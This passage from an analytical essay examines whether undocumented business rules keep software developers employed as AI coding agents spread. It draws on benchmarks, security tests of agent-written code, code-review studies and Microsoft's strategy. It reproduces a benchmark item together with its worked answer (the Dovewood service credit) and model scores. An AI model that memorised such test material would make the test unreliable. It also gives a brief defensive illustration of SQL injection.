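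Companies that sell or study extraction tools acknowledge that the extracted rules need review. Google Cloud's *Extract business rules*, a guide to its own tool, advises customers to check the rules with the people responsible for each business process and remove obsolete ones. Kalohia calls the rules the tool recovers "review candidates, not approved policies".

Once the agent has translated the line into plain English, the branch manager can say whether the promise to the farmers still stands. Without the agent, the firm would have needed a developer to discover that the line existed. This is a loss for anyone whose value to an employer lies in being the only person who can read the old system.

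### The old program as an answer key

A company may also be able to replace a program without deciding what every line is for, as long as the replacement does the same thing. Hobbyists have recently shown how well this can work with AI. For years, volunteers have reconstructed the unreleased source code of old video games from the finished programs, and a single game took a team years. 404 Media reported that hobbyists were now using AI for this work, and that the website decomp.dev was closing because AI had broken the community side of it (*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, October 2026). The task suits agents because software can automatically compare the reconstruction with the original (TechSpot, *Decompilation on Steroids*, October 2026).

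The rental firm could similarly run ten years of rentals through both the old program and the new one, and compare the charges. A new program that billed Alder Roofing $800 would fail, because the old one bills $900. The agent would then have an error to fix, even though neither program had crashed. Nobody would have to explain the grace day. The same method would preserve the fifteen-year-old exemption in the telecoms system if the test data included a suspended account.

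This method has limits. A company rarely replaces a program just to get an identical one, and the old program can't be used to check anything new. It also can't be used to check cases that have never come up, unless somebody thinks to try them. A faithful copy also reproduces every mistake. If the line about branch 4 is a typing error, the comparison will reward the agent for repeating it.

Even so, this is one of the stronger arguments against the third premise. A company with a working system already has most of its routine rules in a form that an agent can test against. Rules are hardest for an agent to find at companies that still do the work by hand.

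### Records that give the wrong impression

The rental firm's old program doesn't contain the rule about Sundays, because the senior clerk works around the program. If a machine due on Saturday comes back on Monday, the program counts two late days and charges for one. The clerk thinks this is unfair because the yard was closed on Sunday, so she enters Sunday as the return date. Another branch enters the true date.

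| Branch | Due back | Actually returned | Return date in the records | Charge for the excavator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest branch | Saturday | Monday | Sunday | $0 |
| North branch | Saturday | Monday | Monday | $300 |

Both invoices follow the program's formula exactly, so an agent that checked them would find no errors and no sign of a special rule. The only clue is that the oldest branch seems to receive machines on a day when nobody is there. An agent might notice that if it had a reason to compare the return dates with the opening hours.

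Gruenbaum and colleagues wrote eight questions that depend on facts of this sort, which they call hidden knowledge. Neither the question nor any document states the fact, and the record that seems to contain the answer is misleading, but other data implies the truth. One question asks what service credit, a discount for poor service, the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics.

On a recorded call on 22 August 2024, the salesperson promised a service credit that she said was not yet in the paperwork. The credit was five percentage points for every calendar month of the contract in which the customer had to open an urgent support ticket, starting from the first such month, up to a maximum of fifteen points. The contract in Salesforce, which is the obvious place to look, runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024, and its service credit field contains 0.

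The agent then has to find the tickets in Zendesk. Dovewood opened eleven, of which four were urgent:

```
6 December 2023
1 March 2024
31 May 2024
18 September 2024

4 months × 5 points = 20, reduced to the maximum of 15
```

The right answer is a 15% credit for the ten months from December 2023 to September 2024, when the contract ends. An agent has to get the percentage, start date and duration right. An agent that relies on the contract will report that the company owes nothing.

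Six models attempted the eight questions, each in one setup that could run code and one that could not. Each of these 12 agents attempted every question three times, for 24 runs per agent.

| Model | Correct without running code | Correct when able to run code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
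| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Sonnet 5 did as well as Fable 5.1 on the questions with written rules, but here it got a third as many right as Fable 5.1. Using code made no detectable difference. A script can read every record quickly, but somebody still has to work out which records matter.

The kind of clue made a large difference:

| What the answer depends on | Correct runs, all agents |
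|---|---|
| A remark on a recorded call (four questions, including the service credit) | 54 of 144 |
| The method behind an old sales report | 12 of 36 |
| Which of two sales systems has the official figure for a deal | 7 of 36 |
| Which of several renewal offers a customer signed | 1 of 36 |
| Which of two project lists is still in use | 0 of 36 |

Fable 5.1 without code found the answer in all 12 of its runs on the questions about calls. So a strong agent can find one spoken sentence in thousands of calls and apply it correctly. The old report listed a salesperson's deals and the amount the company expected from each, but not the rules for calculating those amounts. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, inferred the rules from the figures and applied them to current deals in every run.

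On the questions in the bottom two rows, the agents gave only one correct answer in 72 runs. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 84, but 12 agents with three runs on each of two questions make 72.) Each renewal offer stated how long its price was valid, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. One of the project lists had stopped changing on a particular date. No single sentence identified the right record. The agents using the two best models searched less on these two questions than on any of the others, and they never declined to answer. They seem to have stopped at a plausible record, much as the programmer who charges $800 stops at a plausible formula.

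These results come from a single invented company, and 24 runs per agent leave a lot of uncertainty. Fable 5.1 was correct in 18 of 24 runs, with a 95% interval of 55% to 88%. The test is also artificial in ways that could raise or lower the scores. The remarks appear at the end of unrelated calls, and the agents couldn't ask anybody, though SWE-Clar showed how much asking can help. Nobody has measured how well a person would do with the same records. Gruenbaum and colleagues work for Eon, which developed the benchmark.

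Still, this is the best evidence for the third premise. An employee would know which project list was in use because she would use it every day. But Gruenbaum and colleagues point out that the missing knowledge is a few facts that a new employee learns in her first weeks. They suggest writing such facts down for agents, though they have not yet tested this.

### Polanyi, Naur and the limits of writing things down

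An older idea suggests that writing things down would not be enough. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a face among a thousand others without being able to say how. His claim is that people can't put some of what they know into words, which is stronger than saying they forget to mention it.

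The clerk can state the rule about Sundays in one sentence when asked, so it is not tacit in Polanyi's sense. A better example of tacit knowledge would be her feeling that a customer who wants an excavator for "just one more day" is going to keep it for a month. She may be right nine times out of ten without knowing how she can tell.

But such a feeling is seldom part of the business logic. A program can only carry out a rule that somebody has made explicit, so a rule is no longer tacit once a developer has coded it. The clerk still makes the judgments, so Polanyi's argument is a stronger defense of her job than of the developer's. A good developer may also have tacit skills, though, such as a sense that a client's answer is too simple to be true.

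Polanyi also noted that the police could help a witness describe a face by offering a selection of noses and mouths. People can convey more of what they know when they are given a suitable way to express it. Asking the clerk about a machine that was due on Saturday and returned on Monday helps in the same way.

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, rather than the code or its documentation. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the world, say why each part is the way it is, and see how best to change it. His main example was a team that took over a compiler, a program that translates code for the computer. The team had the full documentation and could consult the original programmers, but several of the additions they proposed ignored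 features the design already had for the purpose, and would have spoiled the design. The original programmers saw this immediately. Naur concluded that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from documents alone, and that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, tested something close to this with AI agents. They first gave an agent all the existing code that a new function would depend on, which helped only a little. Adding the agent's own summary of that code helped even less. In one case the new function ran without error but failed every test because it broke two conventions not stated in the project's code.

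PRAXIS has the agent practise by removing the body of an existing function and asking the agent to rewrite it. The system runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. After up to three rounds of corrections, the agent writes notes on what it has learned. Each note records a lesson, when it applies, the evidence for it and how reliable it seems. When an agent later opens a related part of the code, the notes appear automatically, because an agent wouldn't search for a convention it had no information about.

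| Agent | Tasks solved without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.8% |
| OpenHands with Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| SWE-Agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% |

On this evidence, Naur was partly right, because practice taught the agents things they had missed when reading. But notes taken directly from the code, without any practice, raised the first agent's score to 27.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. Jiang and colleagues' own figures suggest that much of this knowledge can be recovered by analysing the code directly, although they say it cannot. The notes also helped with tasks the agent had not practised, so at least some of the "theory" could be written down.

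A written store can also hurt an agent's performance. Another system in the comparison, SWE-Exp, saves lessons from an agent's earlier attempts, and with it the first agent solved only 7.8% of the tasks. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to lessons that were too general and that nobody had checked for quality. Kalohia's tool relies on analysts to check its rules, and each correction they make becomes an example or a glossary entry for later runs.

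The evidence from PRAXIS is limited in two ways. First, its main test projects are AI software frameworks, not payroll or claims systems. Jiang and colleagues classify about a third of the notes they sampled as "business rules", but these include conventions for scoring a model in training. Second, the practice works only because the agent can check its work against the original function. An agent could learn the line about branch 4 this way, but not the rule about Sundays, because the clerk applies that rule by changing the date and it never appears in the program.

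Naur's point about knowing why each part is there also applies to a company's written rules, which should include the reasons for them. Suppose the rental firm's notes for its agents include "Sundays do not count as late days", and the next year the oldest branch starts opening on Sundays. An agent with only that sentence would go on giving customers a free day. If the note also gave the closed yard as the reason, the agent could flag the rule for review. The clerk knows the reason, but she may not think to include it unless somebody asks.

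## Missing rules, security flaws and the work of review

If an agent never learns a rule, someone testing or reviewing the program may still notice that it is missing, though this is hard to spot. Developers do much of the testing and reviewing, so that work could keep them employed even where agents write most of the code.

Suppose the rental firm's manager asks for a way to let staff waive all or part of a late charge. She forgets to say that only a branch manager may waive more than $500. An agent might write this:

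```
def waive(rental, amount):
    if amount <= 0 or amount > rental.late_charge:
        raise Error("Invalid amount")
    rental.late_charge = rental.late_charge - amount
```

The code refuses amounts that make no sense and subtracts the rest from the charge. The agent then writes three tests from the same request:

| Test | What the test expects | Result | What the firm wants |
|---|---|---|---|
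| A clerk waives $300 of Alder Roofing's $900 | The charge becomes $600 | Pass | The charge becomes $600 |
| A clerk tries to waive $1,000 | The program refuses | Pass | The program refuses |
| A clerk waives the whole $900 | The charge becomes zero | Pass | The program refuses |

The last test confirms that the program does something the firm forbids. Programmers often measure how many lines of code their tests run, and these tests run all of them. The program is missing the lines that would compare the amount with $500 and check who is asking, but this measure can't reveal that because it covers only lines that exist.

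People are also less likely to report this kind of fault. If the program stopped branch managers from waiving a charge, one of them would complain the same day. A clerk who can waive too much has no reason to complain, and neither does the customer. The firm might find out only if somebody wonders why the year's late charges are so low.

### Flaws that ordinary code avoids

Security tests check for programs that allow too much, so they give some evidence on missing rules. In December 2025, the security company Tenzai had five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) build the same three web applications from identical prompts. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*, the 15 programs contained 69 vulnerabilities. This result is early, and the agents are now about a year old.

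None of the programs had an exploitable SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker smuggle commands to the database through an ordinary form. The difference between unsafe and safe code is small:

```
"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + typed + "'"     # unsafe

"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", typed            # safe
```

In the first line, whatever the visitor types becomes part of the command. In the second, the database receives the command and the text separately and treats the text only as a name to look up. The agents also avoided exploitable cross-site scripting. In this kind of attack, an attacker saves a script in a field such as the customer's name, and the script runs in the browser of the next clerk who opens the record.

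In the summary of its talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026), Tenzai attributes these good results to built-in protections. The agents consistently used the safe kind of query. They often failed to clean up user input, but the standard tools they used to build the screens kept the scripts from running.

The agents did worse at permissions. They handled basic rules reasonably well but struggled as the rules became more complex, even though the prompts were clear and detailed. One of the most common faults was an endpoint that did not properly check who was making a request. At the rental firm, the program might hide the "Waive" button from clerks while the endpoint behind it still accepted a waiver from anyone logged in. Business knowledge would not have prevented such faults, because the agents already had the rules.

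In other cases the prompts left the rule out. They didn't say that the quantity in a shop order must be positive, and four of the five agents built shops that accepted negative orders. Three also allowed products with negative prices. Tenzai attributes this to agents depending mainly on explicit instructions, while human developers have a common-sense idea of how a business works. But almost every shop requires positive quantities, so a model could learn that rule from public code, which it couldn't do for the rental firm's $500 limit.

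All five agents also wrote code that allowed server-side request forgery, in which a user makes the program fetch any web address they choose. If the rental program let customers supply a link to a logo for their invoices, someone could supply the address of the firm's internal payroll server instead. To prevent this, the programmer has to know which addresses the program has good reason to visit, and these differ from one company to the next.

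Some of the omissions had standard fixes. For example, the agents almost never limited repeated log-in attempts. A database query is safe if a programmer writes it in the usual way, but she has to remember to add a log-in limit.

| Problem | What prevents it | What Tenzai's agents did |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | The usual way of writing a query | Avoided it |
| Unlimited log-in attempts | A standard feature that somebody must add | Almost never added it |
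| Negative orders | A rule that nearly all shops share | Four of five allowed them |
| A clerk waives $900 | A limit that the rental firm chose | Not tested |

Tenzai then tried three ways of improving the programs: general security instructions, a second agent that added security requirements to the prompt, and a security review by the coding agent itself. These fixed many of the problems but not all. None of them requires a developer, but they could not supply the $500 limit.

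### Permissions in larger programs

Xint, another security company, ran a larger test in 2026. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* reports 434 flaws in 28 programs. Agents built 27 small programs from scratch, some from a careful specification for a link-shortening service and others from the casual request "make me a simple board". The other was Gnuboard7, a large message-board application that AI had restructured to make it more secure.

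These results can't show whether a good specification makes software safer, because the careful and casual requests were for different applications, only Anthropic's models built the carefully specified one, and Xint reports both applications' flaws together.

Xint's comparison between small and large programs is more relevant to business software:

| Type of flaw | 27 small programs | Gnuboard7 |
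|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 196 | 238 |
| Users can reach things beyond their permissions | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |
| Cross-site scripting and similar injection | 3 (2%) | 32 (13%) |
| Faults when two things happen at once | 10 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

In the small programs, the agents' code usually stopped one user from editing another's post. In the large one, somebody who managed one board could edit a different board. At the rental firm, the same flaw would let a manager who runs one branch waive charges at every branch. Xint suggests that a simple ownership check is easy because it sits in one place, while a rule in a large program may apply to hundreds of endpoints, so the AI misses a few. The last row of the table covers the kind of fault that lets two branches promise the same excavator.

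However, Gnuboard7 is only one application, and *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* (Leano, 2026) describes it as originally built by people, so some of its flaws may be older than the AI's changes. Xint had no programs written entirely by people for comparison. Its report also contradicts itself, stating on one page that Xint proved the 434 flaws exploitable and on another that nobody ran them as live attacks.

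Tenzai and Xint both sell security services, so they benefit when companies worry about AI-written code. But an academic benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, reports even worse results. Its 186 tasks are hard by design, because they come from real projects in which human developers had made security mistakes. The best-performing agent, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. Hints about the likely flaws did not solve the problem.

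All these tests used models older than the ones leading the building benchmarks in December 2026. The newest models in Xint's test were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Newer models may well avoid more of the standard flaws, and perhaps the negative orders too.

Ordinary security scanners are little help with missing rules. They search for known dangerous patterns, and the waiver code contains none. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* explains that these scanners do not check whether a program applies its permission rules everywhere. The explanation comes from a study by DryRun, which sells a different kind of scanner.

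### Code review at 718 companies

Many companies require a colleague to read new code before it is added to the program. A developer submits a batch of changes, called a pull request, and the reviewer approves it, comments on it or asks for revisions. If reviewing code takes as much work as it did before AI assistants, faster coding will leave more changes waiting for review.

Chen and Stratton studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), using data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The paper's August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code changes, calendar entries, and tasks in Jira, a program many teams use to track their work.

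The firms adopted AI tools at different times, which makes a comparison possible. Suppose one firm starts using agents in March and a similar one waits until November. Over the summer, weekly pull requests rise from 100 to 130 at the first firm and from 100 to 107 at the second. The estimated effect of the agents is

```
(130 − 100) − (107 − 100) = 23
```

since seven of the extra pull requests would probably have come anyway. Chen and Stratton combined many such comparisons, a method known as a staggered difference-in-differences design. It works only if the two groups of firms would have developed similarly without AI. They argue that this is plausible because the timing depends heavily on how long each firm takes over legal approval, security checks and trials. It could still be wrong if early adopters were changing in other ways at the same time.

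Older AI assistants raised lines of code by 12% and pull requests by 5%, but neither increase was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, and both increases were statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, the number of Jira tasks that teams completed and put into use rose only slightly, as did the number of whole projects or features. Neither rise was significant, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. To check whether teams were taking on bigger tasks, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time did not change.

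Coding agents created more work for reviewers. According to Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), the August paper found that the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, from 13% to about 25%, while the average pull request stayed the same size. This suggests that the code needed more repair, though it could also mean that reviewers became stricter. One engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said that, after AI-generated code caused outages, the company began requiring a senior colleague to approve such code.

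In November, Chen and Stratton published an updated version with five more months of data. Woodruff (2026) summarises its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
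| Completed tasks | No significant change | +14%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The new estimate for completed tasks is higher than the 12% that the August data had ruled out. The two samples differ, but the result suggests that the lack of extra output may not be permanent. Still, pull requests rose by 35.7% and completed tasks by only 13.7%, so firms needed about 19% more pull requests per completed task (1.357 / 1.137 ≈ 1.19).

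Review may not explain the whole gap. Jellyfish, discussing an earlier version of the study, suggests that teams may also be waiting for requirements, design decisions, testing or coordination with other teams. Waiting for requirements would fit the argument that business knowledge limits what AI can deliver, but Jellyfish offers it only as one possible explanation.

### What happened to jobs at these firms

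Chen and Stratton detected no effect of agents on employment. They rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employees, whom they counted through LinkedIn, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in engineers, whom they counted through activity recorded by Jellyfish.

The first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most employees at many firms are not engineers. If a fifth of a firm's employees are engineers and it cuts 13% of them, its total employment falls by

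```
0.20 × 13% = 2.6%
```

which is within both limits. The study is therefore good evidence against mass layoffs at firms that adopted agents before the spring of 2026, but it could miss a loss of one engineering job in ten. It also compares firms with each other, so it would not detect a fall that affected adopters and non-adopters equally, which national employment data might show.

According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 23% and labour spent on review rose by 43%. This helps explain how a firm can automate much of its coding and still keep its engineers, at least for a while.

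It also gives employers a strong reason to automate review. In Chen and Stratton's five-year simulation, software output rises by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. Simulations that far ahead are speculative, but if the difference is anywhere near that large, companies will try to speed up review. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect AI to ease such bottlenecks as it improves.

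### When reviewers stop commenting

Woodruff had expected most teams to approve whatever the agents produced, but he withdrew that claim when he saw the November results. Reviews at these firms had become slower and drew more comments, and the number of bug reports per developer had not changed significantly. He still suspects that companies that pay for software to track their engineers are more disciplined than most.

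At least one company fits his original prediction. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a business that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, the company had nearly reached the target and attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

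Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months, automated tools were reviewing more of them than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Yet developers did not have to undo or repair a larger share of the changes afterwards.

Awan's study of 669 developers, *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (2026), also found that reviews had become faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same change occurred in projects without agents. So agents may not be the cause, and a company's own review rules probably matter more than whether it uses agents.

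The steady numbers of bug reports and repairs are encouraging evidence about crashes and broken screens, but they are weak evidence about missing rules, because somebody has to notice a problem before reporting it. The rental program could let clerks waive $900 for years without anyone filing a bug report.

He and colleagues also found that developers gained most from AI in projects started since 2022, and barely at all in older ones. This matters for line-of-business software, much of which is old. Undocumented rules could be one reason for the difference, though older code is also harder to change for technical reasons.

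### What a reviewer needs to know

A reviewer usually compares the code with the request. For the waiver, both leave out the $500 limit. A careful reviewer who has never worked with the rental firm might improve the error message or ask for another test, but she wouldn't notice the missing limit unless she already knew about it or wondered whether a clerk should be able to cancel any charge.

Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code carried out 83% of reviews in the November data. He concludes that companies cannot easily shorten the review queue by hiring, since a new reviewer has to learn the system first. This somewhat supports the argument that knowledge protects developers' jobs. But knowing the code is different from knowing the business, and the comment counts do not show how many comments were about business rules. Many could have been about naming, duplicated code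 or slow queries, which an outsider can spot.

Osmani reports in *Agentic Code Review* that an AI agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub. In Chen and Stratton's August data, nearly 80% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but Pipeline Mag reports that the tools commented on only about 11% of pull requests. The company that He and colleagues studied relied on AI reviewers far more heavily.

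An AI reviewer can help with anything it can check against the code or a written source. For example, it might detect that an endpoint doesn't check the user's role, or that two branches could save at the same moment. But if it receives only the manager's request, it will be missing the same rule that the agent was missing when it wrote the waiver code. In a related problem from the FeatureArc tests, an agent misread the specification and carried the mistake into both its code and its tests.

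The rental firm could also give the reviewer its branch manual, and the reviewer could then report that the code ignores a limit on waivers. That would work for every rule in the manual. It could also work for some rules the manual leaves out, because a reviewer can ask the branch manager, "May a clerk waive the whole charge?" She can answer without reading any code. Somebody can then add the missing test, which the program will have to pass after every later change.

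AI can probably take over much of the review work from developers, including checks against written rules. The part that depends on unwritten business knowledge may take only a short conversation with a manager, but a person or a tool has to recognize when that conversation is needed.

### Who answers for a wrong invoice or payslip

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a person to remain accountable for what software does, but several people could be accountable for a wrong invoice or payslip.

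An employee underpaid for overtime will ask her employer for the money, whether the mistake was made by an AI agent, a developer or a clerk who typed the wrong date.

Inside the company, blame depends on the type of error. If the specification includes the right overtime rate but the program uses another, whoever approved the code should have caught it. In the case of the missing $500 limit, the agent built what the manager requested, and the reviewer confirmed that it had. The manager was the only person involved who knew about the limit, so she is the most responsible. Business staff, rather than developers, can therefore be accountable for a missing rule.

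A company may still want a developer to share responsibility for the program. A manager can explain what a waiver should do, but she can't easily tell whether the program enforces the waiver's limit on every screen and endpoint. She might reasonably refuse to take responsibility for a payroll or billing program unless someone with technical knowledge has checked it. An employer could also make a developer responsible for asking about limits and exceptions, so the developer's job would include finding missing rules as well as checking the code.

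The approval rule that followed the outages is an example of this response. The company kept using agents but required senior engineers to approve the agents' code. Such a requirement protects experienced developers more than beginners, but it doesn't require many experienced developers. The same engineer, who was a junior, described a project where a single senior colleague had the authority to approve changes and could look at the junior's work about once a week.

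## Whether business staff or AI agents take over the rules

The manager who forgot to mention the $500 limit on waivers knew about it, and the developer could have learned it only from her or a colleague. This casts doubt on the fourth premise, that developers hold the business knowledge or that employers need them to get it from the people who do. The manager might describe the program to an AI tool herself, or the firm might give its rules to an AI agent that decides each late charge as it comes up, with no separate code for the calculation.

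### Staff who build their own tools

Business staff know the rules first-hand, so they see mistakes sooner than a developer would. If a senior clerk built her own screen for late returns, she would notice on the first Monday that it had wrongly charged a late fee for Sunday, and she could have the AI fix it that morning.

Emerson College in the United States has gone further with this than most employers. *Vibe Coding in Production* (Basgen and Frain, 2026) describes how the college began building software with Claude in the fall of 2025, running code that nobody had read. The first application deals with account problems at the help desk. Alumni want old data from a disabled account, contractors need access but have no record in the college's main system, and former employees ask for a tax form a year after leaving. These requests involve so many exceptions that the students who staff the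 desk used to pass them to senior colleagues. Now the students can handle many of them through a single interface connected to more than twenty systems. The application saved $52,754 in vendor costs in its first few months, and the college now uses seven AI-built applications.

This is good evidence, because the account rules are complicated and the tools have lasted. But managing accounts is IT work, so the people who knew those rules probably had technical skills too. The college also gave its builders a standard setup with log-ins, activity logs and a record of every change to the code, which a rental clerk would need someone to provide.

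*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer whose situation is closer to the clerk's. After taking an online AI course, she made a school-trips app for herself and her colleagues. She wrote a specification in Romanian, had the AI build the app from it, tested the result and got the bugs corrected. The AI made significant mistakes, but she got the app she wanted without expert help.

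Surveys suggest that such builders are no longer unusual. Gillespie (2026), in *34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming*, reports on 818 US workers who had used AI to build or deploy a tool for work in the previous year. About 278 had neither studied programming at college nor worked as developers. Of this group, 54% said most or all of their tools were still in use, and 49% had released at least four tools in a year. Major problems had affected 92% of them, compared with 90% of the people with a programming background.

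The survey left out anyone who had tried and given up, and Zapier, which commissioned it, sells software for connecting such tools. McKeon's *The build vs. buy shift* covers some of the failures. In late 2025, Retool, which also sells building tools, surveyed 817 customers and other builders, 36% of whom were engineers. It found that 51% had built software their teams were using, while 14% had tried but not got that far. The most common obstacle was a lack of technical knowledge (23%), followed by lost priority or budget and faulty AI code (22% each).

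The label "non-developer" can also cover people with programming experience. In *You Don't Have To Be a Developer To Benefit From Vibe Coding*, Patterson (2026) describes building a tool for Verizon's sales teams in under a week. He is a sales engineer and says he is not a software developer, but he studied web development and wrote code until 2014.

Most of these tools probably contain few business rules. In Gillespie's survey, builders without a programming background mainly made data analysis tools, forms and chatbots. The human resources team at Netlify, a web-hosting company that sells the AI tool the team used, replaced a survey platform with its own app, and participation rose from 50% to 87%. A staff survey app has to keep answers anonymous, but it doesn't need rules as complex as those for overtime in a payroll system.

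Some of these tools replace a purchased product, so they displace the work of developers at another company. In the Retool survey, 35% of respondents had replaced at least part of a product they used to pay for. Slow vendor support led a manager at Harmonic, which helps investors find startups, to rebuild a tool that had cost $20,000 a year. Harmonic now runs 33 internal apps.

### Knowing a rule and stating it completely

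Defenders of developers' jobs reply that stating rules takes a different skill from knowing them. Somebody has to describe every case, anticipate the exceptions and get departments to agree.

Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested part of this on 100 students. The students looked at sample applications and described them to an AI agent, which built its own versions. They could try out the results and ask for changes, but they never saw any code. A human grader then scored the final applications. The scores correlated with the students' achievement in computer science (r = 0.39) and with their writing skill (r = 0.29). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that it accounts for:

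```
Computer science:   0.39² = 0.15
Writing:            0.29² = 0.08
```

So training in computing seems to help even people who never look at code, and it still predicted success after Thorgeirsson and colleagues controlled for general reasoning ability. But each skill explains less than half of the variation in success. The students also had an example of the right answer in front of them, so the test did not measure what a clerk does best, which is knowing what the program should do.

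Experience also affects how people check the result. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who build software by prompting. The three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-written code. But some non-developers, and no one in the other two groups, reported never checking it before use, while about 45% of the professionals said they always did.

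A clerk can check the late charge without reading any code, though she would miss a hidden fault in the permissions. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because few studies have compared novices' software with experts'. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, drew on 144 sources to compare audiences and tasks but could report no finding on how the two groups' results differ.

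Getting departments to agree is harder than describing one department's work. Suppose two of the rental firm's branches each build a tool for late returns. Both managers describe their rules fully and correctly, and both tools work, but one counts Sundays as late days and the other doesn't. If the whole firm shared one program, somebody would have to ask which branch is right, but with separate tools the question may never come up. Separate tools are common. In the Retool survey, 60% of respondents had built something outside the IT department's oversight in the past year.

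A developer who builds the shared program and an AI agent that interviews both managers are each likely to discover this disagreement, but neither has the authority to settle it. The firm needs someone or something to compare the branches' rules, but it doesn't have to be a developer.

Business staff may be less willing to maintain their tools for years. At Emerson, the AI leaves replaced code in place until someone removes it, and bad architecture remains until someone criticises it. In a survey of IT leaders by Appian, which sells its own platform for building business applications, 96% expected AI-built apps to increase their technical debt, meaning the future work that poorly built software creates (Shepherd, 2026, *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion*). More than half expected deploying and maintaining such apps to take at least 20% of their innovation budgets within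 two years. These figures are expectations, not measured costs, and Appian has a commercial interest in the subject.

François Zaninotto, who runs a software firm, argues in *AI Coding Assistants Are the New Compilers* (July 2025) that the most important skill is now describing a business need clearly, traditionally the business analyst's job. But he found that the AI got stuck about 10% of the time, and he thought a large application still needed a developer to maintain it. The 10% figure is old by now. Even if it were current, a developer who steps in for one problem in ten could support several departments at once.

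### Nadella's claim and Microsoft's products

A firm could also avoid writing most of its rules as code. In a December 2024 podcast interview, Satya Nadella called business applications "essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic". Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?* quotes him predicting that all of that logic would move into AI agents that could update many databases at once, after which companies would start replacing the databases too.

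When Alder Roofing brings back the excavator, an agent at the rental firm might read the rental record, the customer's agreement and the branch manual. It would decide that the charge is $900, enter that in the rentals table and create an invoice in the accounting package. The tables would still store the records, but no code would contain the formula. To change the late charge, the firm would edit a sentence in the manual.

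Others in the industry doubted that this would happen soon. Fisher (2024), in *Microsoft CEO*, quotes the investor Ivan Landabaso, who found the idea compelling but thought moving the logic would be slow and complex. He expected legacy systems to persist and large companies to take years to make the change.

By 2026, Nadella was putting more emphasis on which parts of existing applications should stay. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), an interview recorded at Microsoft's developer conference, he defended their data structures: "my general ledger better be a general ledger." He also wanted to keep some of their business logic, and gave the example of Power BI, Microsoft's program for charts and dashboards. Somebody at each company has already worked out how to calculate every figure on a dashboard, and he wants agents to be able to use those definitions, which is very different from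 having agents replace them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he said that "software is alive", but that companies like his had tied data, logic and screens together and now had to rebuild them for agents.

Microsoft's recent products fit the later version better. In November 2026, Teper (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, described the AI assistant Copilot as the "front door" to business processes. He called Dynamics 365, Microsoft's applications for sales, finance and similar work, the "agentic system of record". The next day, Koesmarno (2026), in *Business Applications in Work IQ is now generally available*, announced the general release of a feature that gives Copilot and other agents business context from Dynamics 365. Nearly two years after Nadella predicted that business applications would collapse, Microsoft still sells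 them, with an agent as the interface.

Some agents at Microsoft do run operations. Nadella told Latent Space that the team managing the company's network, which deals with more than 500 fibre operators, built an agent system called Miles to answer emails about broken cables and arrange repairs. The team then asked for more tokens, the units in which companies pay for AI use, instead of more staff, which suggests it will have fewer job openings. But ordinary business code never handled such emails well, so processing an invoice is a better test of Nadella's original claim.

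### A formula in code or a decision each time

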